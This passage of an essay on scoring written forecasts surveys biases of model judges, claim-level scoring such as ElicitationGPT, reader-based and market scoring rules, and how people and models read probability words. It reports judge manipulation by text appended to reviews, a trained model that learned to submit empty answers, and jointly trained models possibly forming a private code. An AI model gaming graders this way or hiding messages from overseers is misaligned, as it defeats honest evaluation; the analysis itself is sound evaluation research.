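Once the outcome is known, the same detail can lower her grade. If she thinks only half of all suspensions would come with an invasion, predicting both is half as likely to prove right as predicting a suspension alone. So grading before the outcome rewards detail, while grading afterwards rewards vagueness. Someone who faces an audience at both times does best with a story that is vivid now and hard to check later, which is close to what Tetlock says pundits produce.

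### Length, style, tone and agreement

Most experiments on the biases of model judges use answers to ordinary questions, not forecasts, but a forecaster could exploit the same biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five model judges on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. In others, both answers had the same content, but one had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other one, so zero means no bias.

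| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Four of the five models preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs preferred it only 57% of the time on average. This gap suggests that the models' preference wasn't simply due to formatting making the answers easier to read. Newer models may have different biases. Soumik found almost no preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that earlier studies had emphasised.

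Length bias varies more between judges, and longer answers are sometimes better. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, each of the five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model grades rose with length, but the link effectively disappeared after adjusting for reference scores of the same texts, so the higher grades were mostly justified.

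Padding can still inflate the grade of a particular text. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. A model judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

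A judge's bias towards confident tone would matter most for forecasts, because it rewards exaggeration. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a model judge may prefer "definitely X" to "likely X, though Y is also possible" even when the hedged answer is more accurate. The paper includes this in a summary of known biases but gives no figure for it, so the size of the effect is unclear. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a related bias towards authority, in which references to research or experts might raise a grade even if they are irrelevant or invented.

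When forecasts are graded before the outcome is known, the obvious strategy is to agree with the judge. Tetlock, quoted in Priceonomics, observes that pundits are in the business of "flattering the prejudices of their base audience", with accuracy as a side constraint, though he did not test this in an experiment. For models, the closest evidence is on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports a self-preference of 10% to 25%, but Soumik found that preferences between families varied and did not always favour the judge's own. Related models may also hold similar beliefs, so some of this self-preference may be agreement.

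### A useful measurement and a weak incentive

Despite these biases, a judge's grades can contain a lot of information. Wu and Hartline used data from three university classes in which students wrote reviews of each other's homework. The instructor had reviewed the same homework and graded the students' reviews. They asked GPT-4 to grade each student's review by comparing it with the instructor's. They then averaged each student's grades over the term and compared GPT-4's ranking of the students with the instructor's using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

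| Class | GPT-4 and instructor | GPT-4 and overall course grade | Instructor and overall course grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, first class | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Algorithms, second class | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mechanism design | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In both algorithms classes, GPT-4 ranked the students much as the instructor did. The agreement was weaker in mechanism design, a graduate course with only 12 students in the data, possibly because GPT-4 had less knowledge of the subject. In all three classes, GPT-4's grades for the reviews tracked the students' overall results about as well as the instructor's did.

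The students had written their reviews for the instructor and had no reason to try to fool GPT-4. Wu and Hartline then simulated such attempts by adding text addressed to the judge at the end of each review. The average grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 in the three classes. The grading instructions included a warning about manipulation and told GPT-4 to give such reviews zero, but it did so for only a tiny fraction of them. Lu and colleagues, citing Wu and Hartline, add that fabricated comments may also raise a review's expected grade. Newer models may be harder to fool in these ways.

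Grades can show high agreement on ordinary texts and still be easy to manipulate. The correlation describes reviews that students wrote anyway, but an incentive also depends on how the judge grades texts that people would write only to score well. Length, for example, is a fair sign of effort until people learn that longer texts get higher grades. If a developer trains a forecasting model on the grades, training will reinforce any text that the judge overrates, even if such text was rare at the start.

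### Rubrics, panels and hidden criteria

A rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for grading each, gives the judge less discretion. The judge for *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, focused on different aspects of a report in different runs, so its scores were inconsistent. The developers had it grade each section separately and answer yes-or-no questions about specific attributes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) adds that a single overall score easily hides critical errors. *DEER* (2025) uses a fixed rubric of 101 items and gives the judge expert guidance, because a model may not know enough to recognise a mistake. That problem gets worse if the forecaster is a model that is more capable than the judge and intends to deceive it.

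Rubrics don't always help judges agree with experts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they raised the judges' average agreement from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 52% to 48% on medical reviews.

Using a rubric does not make the grade proper either. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial reports, asks AI agents 400 questions, such as how a company's prospects will develop, and lets them search only articles published before a cutoff date. A model judge then grades each report on about six criteria, some of which concern events after that date. Each criterion is worth up to 4 points, and a mere mention earns 1.

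If the judge counts naming a possibility as a mention, a report that named every later development without predicting any of them would earn 25% on those criteria, while the best score in the main comparison was 12.8%. Nothing suggests that the agents tried this. But as with OpenEP, failed predictions don't lower the score, so the forecaster has a reason to mention possibilities she thinks are unlikely. A judge that scored each claim separately could penalize failed predictions.

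Xiao and colleagues also trained a model on a reward that combined rubric grades with a judge's view of the report's coherence and evidence. Its score on later events rose from 11.8% to 12.1%, which is too small a change to show that the model learned either to forecast better or to exploit the judge.

Averaging grades from several judges reduces random error but not the errors the judges share. Feng and colleagues make the same point about repeated grades from one model. Soumik's figures suggest that a mixed panel might reduce some biases more than others. Averaged over the five models, the length bias is 0.18, because some judges favour longer answers and others shorter ones, but the formatting bias is still 0.53, because all five are biased in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of automatic judge and finds them "wrong in the same places".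 The two groups of volunteers who graded Kurzweil show that human panels have this problem too.

Judges can also all lack the same information. In Feng and colleagues' study of 26 correct answers missing from the reference lists, model judges that saw only the lists gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. If the judges on a panel all read the same short account of an outcome, they could likewise mark down a forecast for correct predictions that the account leaves out. Forecasters would then score better by predicting the contents of the account instead of the outcome itself.

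The organiser can also keep the criteria secret, as Xiao and colleagues do by grading reports on their own system and not publishing the rubrics. This makes it harder to write a report that merely meets the listed criteria, but a forecaster can still add length or formatting, or mention every possibility, without seeing the list. Someone who can submit repeatedly can also learn from the grades. Training does this automatically, as it did when Damani and colleagues' model learned to submit empty answers.

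Keeping secret what the judge cares about also makes the task harder for honest forecasters. If a forecaster doesn't know whether the judge cares about the next prime minister, the coalition or the budget, she can't tell which of her beliefs to include, so the safest choice is a longer report that mentions them all.

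## Breaking a text into claims and scoring each

An overall grade doesn't show which predictions earned it, and it may subtract nothing for the ones that failed. A scorer can instead draw up a list of claims, record whether a text agrees with each one, and apply a proper scoring rule to each claim. Wu and Hartline did this for the homework reviews on which they had tested direct grading by GPT-4. Their method, ElicitationGPT, uses the language model only to summarise and read the reviews, and leaves the scoring to a formula. It has six steps:

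1. Collect reference texts on similar cases. For homework, these are the instructor's reviews of several submissions to the same assignment.
2. Have the language model extract summary points from them, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
3. Have it mark whether each reference text agrees or disagrees with each point.
4. Count how often each point holds. This frequency is the point's prior, the probability that someone who hasn't read the submission should give it.
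5. Have the model mark whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or is silent.
6. Compare these marks with those for the instructor's review of the same submission, score each point with a proper rule, and combine the scores, for example by averaging them.

The summary points come from all the instructor's reviews of the assignment, so they include mistakes that this submission doesn't contain. A student who alleges every mistake on the list will often be wrong. In step 5, the model has no information about which of the instructor's reviews belongs to the submission, so it can't use that review to interpret a vague remark as correct.

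### Scoring a claim against its prior

For each point, Wu and Hartline use a V-shaped rule. If the prior p is at most one half, and θ is 1 when the point holds and 0 when it doesn't, the formula in Lu and colleagues' paper gives these scores:

- "true": ½ + (θ − p)/(2(1 − p))
- "false": ½ − (θ − p)/(2(1 − p))
- silence: ½

For a prior above one half, "true" and "false" change places and 1 − p replaces p. The table shows the scores for a point with a prior of 0.2.

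| Report | Point holds | Point doesn't hold | Expected by someone who knows only the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| "False" | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule gives the largest rewards for surprising knowledge. A student who knows that this point is true gains 0.5 over silence by saying so. One who knows that it is false gains only 0.125, because it was probably false anyway. A student who agrees with a point whose prior is 0.99 gains almost nothing, since a correct "true" then scores 0.505.

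A student who hasn't read the submission expects a score of 0.5 whatever she writes. Bluffing doesn't change her expected score, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

The corresponding table in the ElicitationGPT paper appears to contain a misprint that swaps the two scores for wrong reports. As printed, a wrong "true" scores 0 and a wrong "false" scores 0.375. A student who knew only the prior would then expect a higher score from writing "false" (0.575) than from writing nothing, so the printed rule is improper.

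### What the proofs assume

Wu and Hartline prove that ElicitationGPT is proper if the language model reads every text correctly and the reporter either knows the truth about each point or knows only its prior, a condition they call know-it-or-not. This condition suits homework reviews fairly well, because a student who has found a gap in a proof can point to it, and one who hasn't looked has no evidence beyond the prior.

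Lu and colleagues state a version of the theorem in which the model may misread a report, as long as it does so less than half the time. If the prior is 0.2 and the model turns a student's "true" into "false" 40% of the time, a student who knows that a point holds expects a score of 0.6 from writing so and 0.5 from staying silent.

But that comparison holds only if the model marks a silent review as silent. If it also marks 40% of silent reviews as "true", a student who knows the point holds expects 0.7 from saying nothing, which is more than she expects from being honest. The error rate has to be low enough that no other text is more likely than the honest one to produce the right mark.

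Another theorem covers people without information, and it holds however badly the model reads. The model turns any text such a person submits, tricks included, into some list of marks. The instructor's review is equally likely to be any of those that supplied the prior, so a proper rule gives no list of marks a higher expected score than "I don't know". The instruction to the judge that raised GPT-4's direct grades could still change the marks, but someone who hadn't read the homework wouldn't know which changes would help. The theorem doesn't cover a student who knows something and manipulates the reader.

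### Agreement with teachers

The table gives rank correlations for two versions of ElicitationGPT. One averages the scores for all points. The other keeps only the two topics with the most summary points, so that students can't raise their scores much with remarks that take no effort, such as comments on a submission's length.

| Class | Instructor's grades, all points | Instructor's grades, two topics | Course grade, all points | Course grade, two topics |
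|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, first class | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Algorithms, second class | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Mechanism design | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

GPT-4's direct grades agreed better with the instructor in the two algorithms classes and worse in mechanism design. The two-topic version tracked the students' course grades better than the direct grades did in all three classes, and better than the instructor's own grades for the reviews did. But the classes had only 12 to 24 students, and Wu and Hartline tried four versions on the same data, so the best version's lead is partly luck.

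The method also depends heavily on how well the model summarises. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the two-topic version's correlation with the instructor fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in the first algorithms class and to 0.11 in the second. Wu and Hartline found that the weaker model tended to scatter related points across different topics, so the filter kept the wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues kept the steps but fitted the scoring rule to human grades. Six numbers define the score for each summary point, one for each combination of the report (agree, disagree or silent) and the truth. Their program chooses the numbers that bring the total closest to the instructor's grades, while ensuring that a reporter who knows the truth does best by stating it and one who knows only the prior does best by staying silent. The fitting can change how much a point counts, but it can't make lying the better strategy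 for either kind of reporter.

On single reviews from the two algorithms classes, the fitted rule correlated at 0.717 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.294 for the average of V-shaped scores. (The table's correlations with the instructor's grades are all higher than 0.294, partly because they compare each student's average over a whole term.) The fitted rule's mean squared error was 1.73 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same grade. The rule gave little weight to points about clarity and a lot to points about correctness. Each assignment had only about 23 reviews, which is few for fitting six numbers per point, so the rule needs testing on reviews that were not used to fit it.

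*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scoring by claim resists manipulation in practice. Its claim-level measure splits the reference text into statements and uses a language model to check whether the submitted text supports each one. It repeats this with a reference text from an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. Generic remarks add little to the score because they fit both references.

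They rewrote peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions without adding information, for example by appending filler or by hedging or exaggerating every statement. The rewrites did not significantly raise the claim-level score in any of the 30 tests. Four model judges that gave overall grades failed between 18 and 26 of the same tests. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 20 as a judge but none when it answered the claim-level questions, so the difference came from the scoring method, not from a better model.

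Splitting the text also helped in tests that removed information, which should lower the score. The claim-level measure failed 3 of these 37 tests, while a version that compared whole texts failed 15. In principle, splitting a text loses information, but models seem to judge single statements more reliably. Across four datasets, however, the claim-level measure correlated less with human ratings (0.20 to 0.47) than the judge GPT-5 mini did (0.26 to 0.63). The tests also used rewrites fixed in advance, whereas a model in training would keep searching for others.

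### From homework to forecasts

None of these experiments scored forecasts, so we can only reason about how well the method would carry over to them. The first difficulty is the prior. An instructor reviews several submissions to the same assignment, but the next election in a particular country happens once, and past elections there had different candidates and parties.

Some forecasts have a set of similar past cases that can supply a prior. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) collected 1,648 takeovers announced between 2022 and 2025. Most were worth over a billion dollars, and 84% of all the deals closed as announced. That frequency could serve as the prior for the next deal. For an election, an organiser would have to use somebody's estimate or a rough comparison, such as how often governments of this kind fall early.

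If the prior is inaccurate, forecasters can gain points without special knowledge. Suppose the organiser gives an early election a prior of 0.2 when every newspaper reader would put it at 0.4. A forecaster who knows only what those readers know can then write "True" and have an expected score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.625. The theorem about uninformed reporters no longer applies, because it assumes that the outcome is a random draw from the cases that supplied the prior.

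The know-it-or-not assumption is a bigger problem, because forecasters usually hold probabilities in between. If the forecaster gives a claim the probability q, "true" has an expected score of

½ + (q − p)/(2(1 − p)),

which is above one half whenever q is greater than p. So she should write "true" if she thinks the claim likelier than the prior, even if she thinks it will probably turn out false.

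In the takeover example, the prior probability that a deal will not close as announced is 16%. Suppose an analyst studies one deal and puts that risk at 25%. Her expected score is 0.55 if she writes "the deal will not close as announced", 0.50 if she writes nothing about it, and 0.45 if she writes "it will close". The rule therefore rewards her for predicting an event that she thinks has only a 25% chance of happening.

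As Wu and Hartline point out, the rule is still proper because it elicits only whether her probability is above or below the prior. But an investor who read her text would take it as a firm prediction of failure. The V-shaped rule suits forecasts only if the text is worded as a comparison, such as "this deal is riskier than most".

The simplest fix is to have the forecaster put a probability on each claim and score it with the Brier score, counting silence as the prior. Stating her true probability then gains her (q − p)² on average compared with silence. An inaccurate prior still affects the score for silence, but no longer affects what she should write. The gain can be small, though, and the analyst who writes "25%" instead of staying silent gains less than 0.01. Jajal and colleagues score their system's probabilities this way, but the Brier score doesn't cover the report the system also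 writes on the risks to each deal.

A scorer can discard a forecaster's stated doubt. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data over time, uses a language model to split each report into at most ten factual claims and instructs it to skip hedges. That is sensible for checking facts, but in a forecast, "the coalition will probably collapse" could become "the coalition will collapse" or be dropped altogether. If the forecaster hedges in words instead of numbers, someone also has to decide what probability "probably" stands for.

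### Who chooses the claims, and when

A list of claims written after the outcome is known over-represents events that happened. Suppose ten events are possible, each with a prior of 0.2, and two occur. A scorer who takes the claims from a newspaper's account will list only those two, so a forecaster who predicted all ten averages 1, the maximum, and one who said nothing averages 0.5. If all ten claims had been listed from the start, predicting everything would have scored 1 on each of the two events that occurred and 0.375 on each of the eight that didn't, for an average of 0.5, the same as saying nothing.

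Xu, Lu and colleagues' measure has a good record against manipulation, but if applied to forecasts, it would not penalize a text for covering every outcome. It would score the text against statements from an account of what happened, then subtract its score against statements from an account of something unrelated, such as a takeover. The subtraction penalizes text that fits any topic. A text that names every candidate for prime minister would match the first account but not the second, so it would escape that penalty.

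Letting each forecaster choose her own claims causes different problems. If the score is the share of claims that come true, she does best by making only safe ones. The State of AI Report makes predictions each year for the following year. It has graded the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Either rate would be impressive if the typical prediction had a 20% chance of coming true and poor if it had an 80% chance, but the counts don't show how likely the predictions were.

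*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) proposes a way to compare forecasts of emerging topics with chance. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the date, the full set of candidate topics, the rule for judging the predictions, and a comparison with picking topics from the same set at random. If half of all candidates grew, a list of topics predicted to grow that is right 50% of the time shows no skill. The paper reports that a search of public sources in September 2026 found no company or public programme that publishes verdicts on its own past lists of emerging topics.

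The number of predictions can be fixed too. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) scores sets of five research ideas against papers that appeared later. For each idea, a program finds the ten most similar papers, and a language model compares the problem and method and judges how far each paper carries out the particular idea. Each idea and each paper can count for at most one credit, so five wordings of one idea can't all score on a single paper. One measure is the share of the five ideas that earn credit. A forecaster maximises it by submitting the ideas most likely to match a paper, which favours fashionable topics and leaves the reader with no information about her confidence.

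The score also depends on how the claims are weighted. *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes month by month how AI might develop up to 2027, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked its first year. Progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace when averaged over categories and 75% when averaged over single predictions, with a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lowest figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central than the other topics. That reason is plausible, but they had also written the scenario, and it would be more convincing if they had fixed the weights before seeing the results. They noted that some passages were already true on publication and so easy to get right. A score based on priors would give these almost no credit.

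For the score to be proper, an organiser should fix the claims, their weights and the rules for judging them before the outcome, and score every forecaster on all of them. A text may leave out many of these claims. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) checked stock analysts' reports against ten fixed questions and found that about 65% didn't discuss payouts to shareholders, while only 3% didn't discuss events that might move the share price. Scoring an omitted claim as if the forecaster had given the prior probability is fair, because a forecaster who has a different view gains by stating it.

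Someone must also establish which claims came true, and that is harder for events that didn't happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) observes that a lack of reports is good evidence that America hasn't attacked Greenland, because everyone would hear about it, but poor evidence that an obscure bureaucratic decision wasn't made. ElicitationGPT has a similar problem when an instructor's review doesn't mention a point. It counts the point as positive, on the assumption that the instructor would have mentioned a fault. For forecasts, it is better to choose claims that an official source will either confirm or refute.

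If the organiser fixes the list of claims in advance, a forecaster gets no reward for predicting something the organiser never thought of, such as A resigning over a scandal. This problem is specific to free text, and such predictions are one of the main reasons to ask for it. An organiser could collect drafts first, add their claims to the list, and then ask every forecaster for a probability on each. The person who thought of the scandal would still be rewarded only for judging its probability well, not for the idea.

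### Four claims about one government

In an earlier example, A takes office, forms a coalition with a small party, loses a budget vote and calls an early election. An organiser could turn this scenario into four claims with a one-year deadline. The priors here are the organiser's estimates, and all the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Prior | Forecaster's probability | Best report under the V-shaped rule | Expected score |
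|---|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes prime minister | 0.4 | 0.5 | "True" | 0.58 |
| The small party joins the government | 0.5 | 0.4 | "False" | 0.60 |
| The government loses a budget vote | 0.1 | 0.3 | "True" | 0.61 |
| There is an early election | 0.2 | 0.3 | "True" | 0.56 |

The text with the best expected score predicts a lost budget vote and an early election, although the forecaster gives each only a 30% chance of happening. If she states probabilities instead and the organiser uses the Brier score, her honest numbers have an expected total of −0.91, compared with −0.98 for silence on all four claims. Each claim's expected score depends only on her probability for that claim, so she can't gain by misreporting any probability, even though the events are connected.

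Scoring claims separately leaves out the connection between them. Suppose a forecaster gives a lost budget vote and an early election a 30% chance each, and thinks the election would almost always follow a lost vote and would rarely happen otherwise. A second forecaster gives the same probabilities but thinks the two events are unrelated.

| What happens | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
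| Lost vote and early election | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Lost vote only | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Early election only | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The two get identical scores whatever happens, because both state 30% for each claim. But they are very different guides for a party official deciding what to do the morning after a lost vote. Given that loss, the first puts the chance of an election at 90% and the second at 30%. The link between the events may be the most valuable part of the scenario, but the forecaster earns nothing for getting it right.

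The organiser can add a fifth claim, that both events happen. Its probability and the two separate probabilities together determine all four numbers in each column. If the first forecaster then stated 9% instead of 27%, she would lose 0.18², or about 0.03, on average.

A conditional question gives a stronger incentive. The organiser asks for the probability of an early election if the government loses the vote, and scores the answer only if the vote is lost. Stating 30% instead of 90% would then add 0.3 × 0.6², or about 0.11, to the expected penalty. The organiser has to choose the condition, because a forecaster would avoid any penalty by choosing one that never comes about.

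Neither addition scores the word "because", since the government might lose the vote and call an election months later for another reason, and both claims would still come true. Covering every connection also takes many questions. Four claims form six pairs, and pairs don't capture everything about three or more events, so an organiser has to pick the few links readers care about.

Asking about related events can also reveal contradictions before the outcome is known. For example, a forecaster contradicts herself if she gives the lost vote a 30% chance but gives the lost vote and an early election together a 40% chance. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asks models for the probability that each of two share prices will move by a certain amount on the same day, and for the probability that both will. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does something similar with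 logical combinations of forecasting questions.

*Consistency Checks* found that models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores, though partly because stronger models do better at both. But a consistent forecast can still be dishonest. The first forecaster could submit the second one's column, which contains no contradiction, and no one could tell from the numbers alone that she doesn't believe it.

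## Scoring a text by what a reader can predict from it

In the example with four claims, the forecaster who saw that a lost budget vote would lead to an early election earned nothing for it unless the organiser asked about the link. Someone who read her report would still learn about it, and could make better forecasts as a result. An organiser can score the report by those forecasts:

1. The organiser writes questions about future events and hides them from the forecaster, who is now the writer.
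2. The writer submits a text in any form she likes.
3. A reader, who can be a person or a language model, reads the text and gives a probability for each question.
4. Once the answers are known, the organiser scores the reader's probabilities with a proper rule and gives the writer that score.

With this method, an explanation can raise the score, and nobody has to extract claims from the text or grade its style. If the report explains why the small party would leave after a lost vote, the reader can answer a question about the coalition that the report doesn't address. Listing every possibility works less well than it did with rubrics, because a reader who takes them all seriously will give high probabilities to events that don't happen.

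If the writer knew the questions, she could submit a list of probabilities. Hiding the questions gives her a reason to cover whatever the organiser might ask about. This may make her text long, unless the reader has limited time or memory.

### Leaving the reader with the writer's probabilities

Suppose one question is whether A's government will last a year. The writer believes it will with probability p, and her text leads the reader to state r. Under the Brier score, she expects

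−(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Her text affects only the first term, so she wants the reader to end up at exactly p. With several questions, she wants to minimize the sum of the squared gaps. If the reader takes her words as she means them, an honest text reduces the gap to zero on every question it covers, and she can't do better.

Suppose the writer is 80% sure and her usual word for that is "likely", but the reader takes "likely" to mean 55%. These meanings and the others in the table are invented.

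| Text | Writer's usual meaning | Reader's probability | Writer's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 80% | 55% | −0.22 |
| "Very likely" | 90% | 70% | −0.17 |
| "Almost certain" | 95% | 80% | −0.16 |
| "Certain" | 100% | 95% | −0.18 |

She does best by exaggerating and writing "almost certain", but has no reason to write "certain", which would push the reader past 80%. The score is proper for the reader's final probability, but not for her words. Her exaggeration informs this reader accurately, but it would mislead anyone who takes "almost certain" to mean 95%. Writing "80%" would also score −0.16, and would inform every reader who takes numbers at face value accurately.

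### Gullible, stubborn and unfamiliar readers

A gullible reader adopts any probability he finds in the text, so the writer's score is the ordinary Brier score of her stated probabilities, and she should state them honestly. But he also believes any evidence she gives. Suppose she is 80% sure because of a tip she can't reveal. She can cite an opinion poll that doesn't exist without hurting her score, as long as the reader ends up at 80% and no question concerns the poll. An organiser who cares about the reasons should therefore include questions that check them.

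When a reader moves only part of the way toward the number he reads, the forecaster can score better by exaggerating. Suppose he starts at 40% and moves half the distance, and she believes the probability is 80%. Writing "80%" brings him to 60%, for an expected score of −0.20, while writing "100%" brings him to 70%, for −0.17. If he moved four fifths of the distance, her best report would be 90%. A reader who never moves gives every text the same score, so she has no incentive at all.

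The reader can reasonably be somewhat stubborn, because he may know things the writer doesn't. If he weighs evidence well, the writer does best to describe her evidence fully and let him combine it with his own.

All these exaggerations require the writer to know how the reader will react. If she doesn't, r is uncertain, and her expected loss from the gap is

(average r − p)² + variance of r.

Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 50%, and half of all readers take "a serious possibility" to mean 20% while the other half take it to mean 80%. The readers' average is right, but she still loses 0.09 compared with writing "50%". She therefore scores better with numbers, or with words that readers understand in the same way. Picking the reader at random from a large group makes it harder to tailor a text to him, but if the group as a whole takes "likely" to mean a lower probability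 than she intends, she still gains by exaggerating.

Readers can also learn a writer's habits. A reader who learns that the events a writer calls "almost certain" happen 80% of the time will read the phrase as 80%, and both will score well. Two language models trained together could develop a private code this way, so an operator should test the texts on readers that took no part in the training.

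### Paying for the improvement

A writer whose reader already knows a lot gets a good score for an empty text. To avoid this, the organiser can ask for the reader's probabilities before and after reading and pay the writer the difference between the two scores. She can't change the earlier score, so her best text stays the same. If the reader moves from r₀ to r₁, she expects

(r₀ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

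If the writer believes the probability is 80% and her text moves the reader from 40% to 80%, her expected payment is 0.16. A text that doesn't change the reader's forecast earns 0, and a writer who knows only what the reader already knew can't expect to earn more.

The reader can then go on to a second writer's text and a third's. In the table, the event in question happens.

| Stage | Reader's probability | Brier score | Payment to the writer |
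|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 40% | −0.36 | |
| After the first text | 55% | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| After the second text | 80% | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| After the third text | 70% | −0.09 | −0.05 |

When the payments are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels out:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) = S₃ − S₀.

This is called a telescoping sum. The organiser pays 0.27 in total, the difference between the last score and the first. However many writers take part, the total can't exceed 0.36 if the event happens, or 0.16 if it doesn't.

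The economist Robin Hanson invented this payment scheme for prediction markets, where it is called a market scoring rule. Traders change the market's probability directly, with no text or reader in between. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes the popular logarithmic version, in which a trader who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p), where b sets the stakes. Each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that the rule works as an ordinary scoring rule when there are few traders and as an automatic market maker when there are many. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adds that paying a group costs the organiser no more than paying one person.

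*Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (2017) shows that paying experts for the change they make to a public forecast's score is equivalent to such a market. That setting is closer to a series of written reports, but whoever reports a piece of evidence first gets all the credit for it, which encourages haste. A writer who can report twice may also gain by lying the first time.

Suppose a reader's forecast is 50% and the writer believes 80%. If she publishes one honest text, she expects a payment of 0.09. Instead, she could first argue the reader down to 20%, at an expected loss of 0.27. A second writer trusts her text and pushes the reader down to 10%. The first writer then publishes an honest text, which moves the reader to 80% and has an expected payment of 0.49. Her expected total is 0.22, which is 0.13 more than she would expect from the single honest text. She expects the second writer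 to lose that same 0.13. Allowing each writer only one text prevents this, unless she has an accomplice.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market that collects evidence, because prices show what a crowd believes but not why. It bases payments on the logarithmic rule and uses a language model as judge. Some of its questions, such as how good a language model is, have no natural resolution date, so they have to be settled from the collected evidence. A trader could then profit by persuading the judge, even of a false answer.

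### How people read probability words

Forecasts without numbers rely on words like "likely", which readers often interpret differently. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour. The head of the State Department's planning staff had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

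Kent and a colleague drew up a scale:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Five probability phrases are enough for most purposes. If the reader knows the scale and takes the middle of each phrase's range, a writer who picks the nearest phrase loses at most about 0.016 in Brier score. If the writer means 65% and the reader understands 20%, the writer loses 0.20.

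Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale. Others, whom he called the poets, thought it gave language a false precision, and he gave up on having it printed in every estimate. A CIA survey from the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

Official scales later became common, but they don't all match. On the UN climate panel's scale, listed in TU Delft's *1.2.2 Verbal Ambiguity and Numerical Uncertainty*, "likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%. Kent treats "likely" as a synonym for "probable", whose range ends at 87%. Readers tend to ignore a scale printed elsewhere in a report. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of presenting the American intelligence scale to 924 people, who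 followed it best when the text gave the numbers next to each word. A writer paid by her reader's score therefore has good reason to put the numbers in her text.

### How language models read and use them

A model reader is cheaper than a person, but it may interpret probability words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", where the models averaged about 51% and people 37%. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word, and people are split on it too, with some giving values near zero and others near 50%.

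In another test, the models chose a word for a given number and later turned the word back into a number. Most came close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance. An organiser can run this test before using a model as a reader.

These tests used isolated words, but the reader of a forecast also has an opinion about the event. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. This effect was much larger in models than in people. Such a model resembles the stubborn reader, so a writer who disagreed with it would gain by exaggerating.

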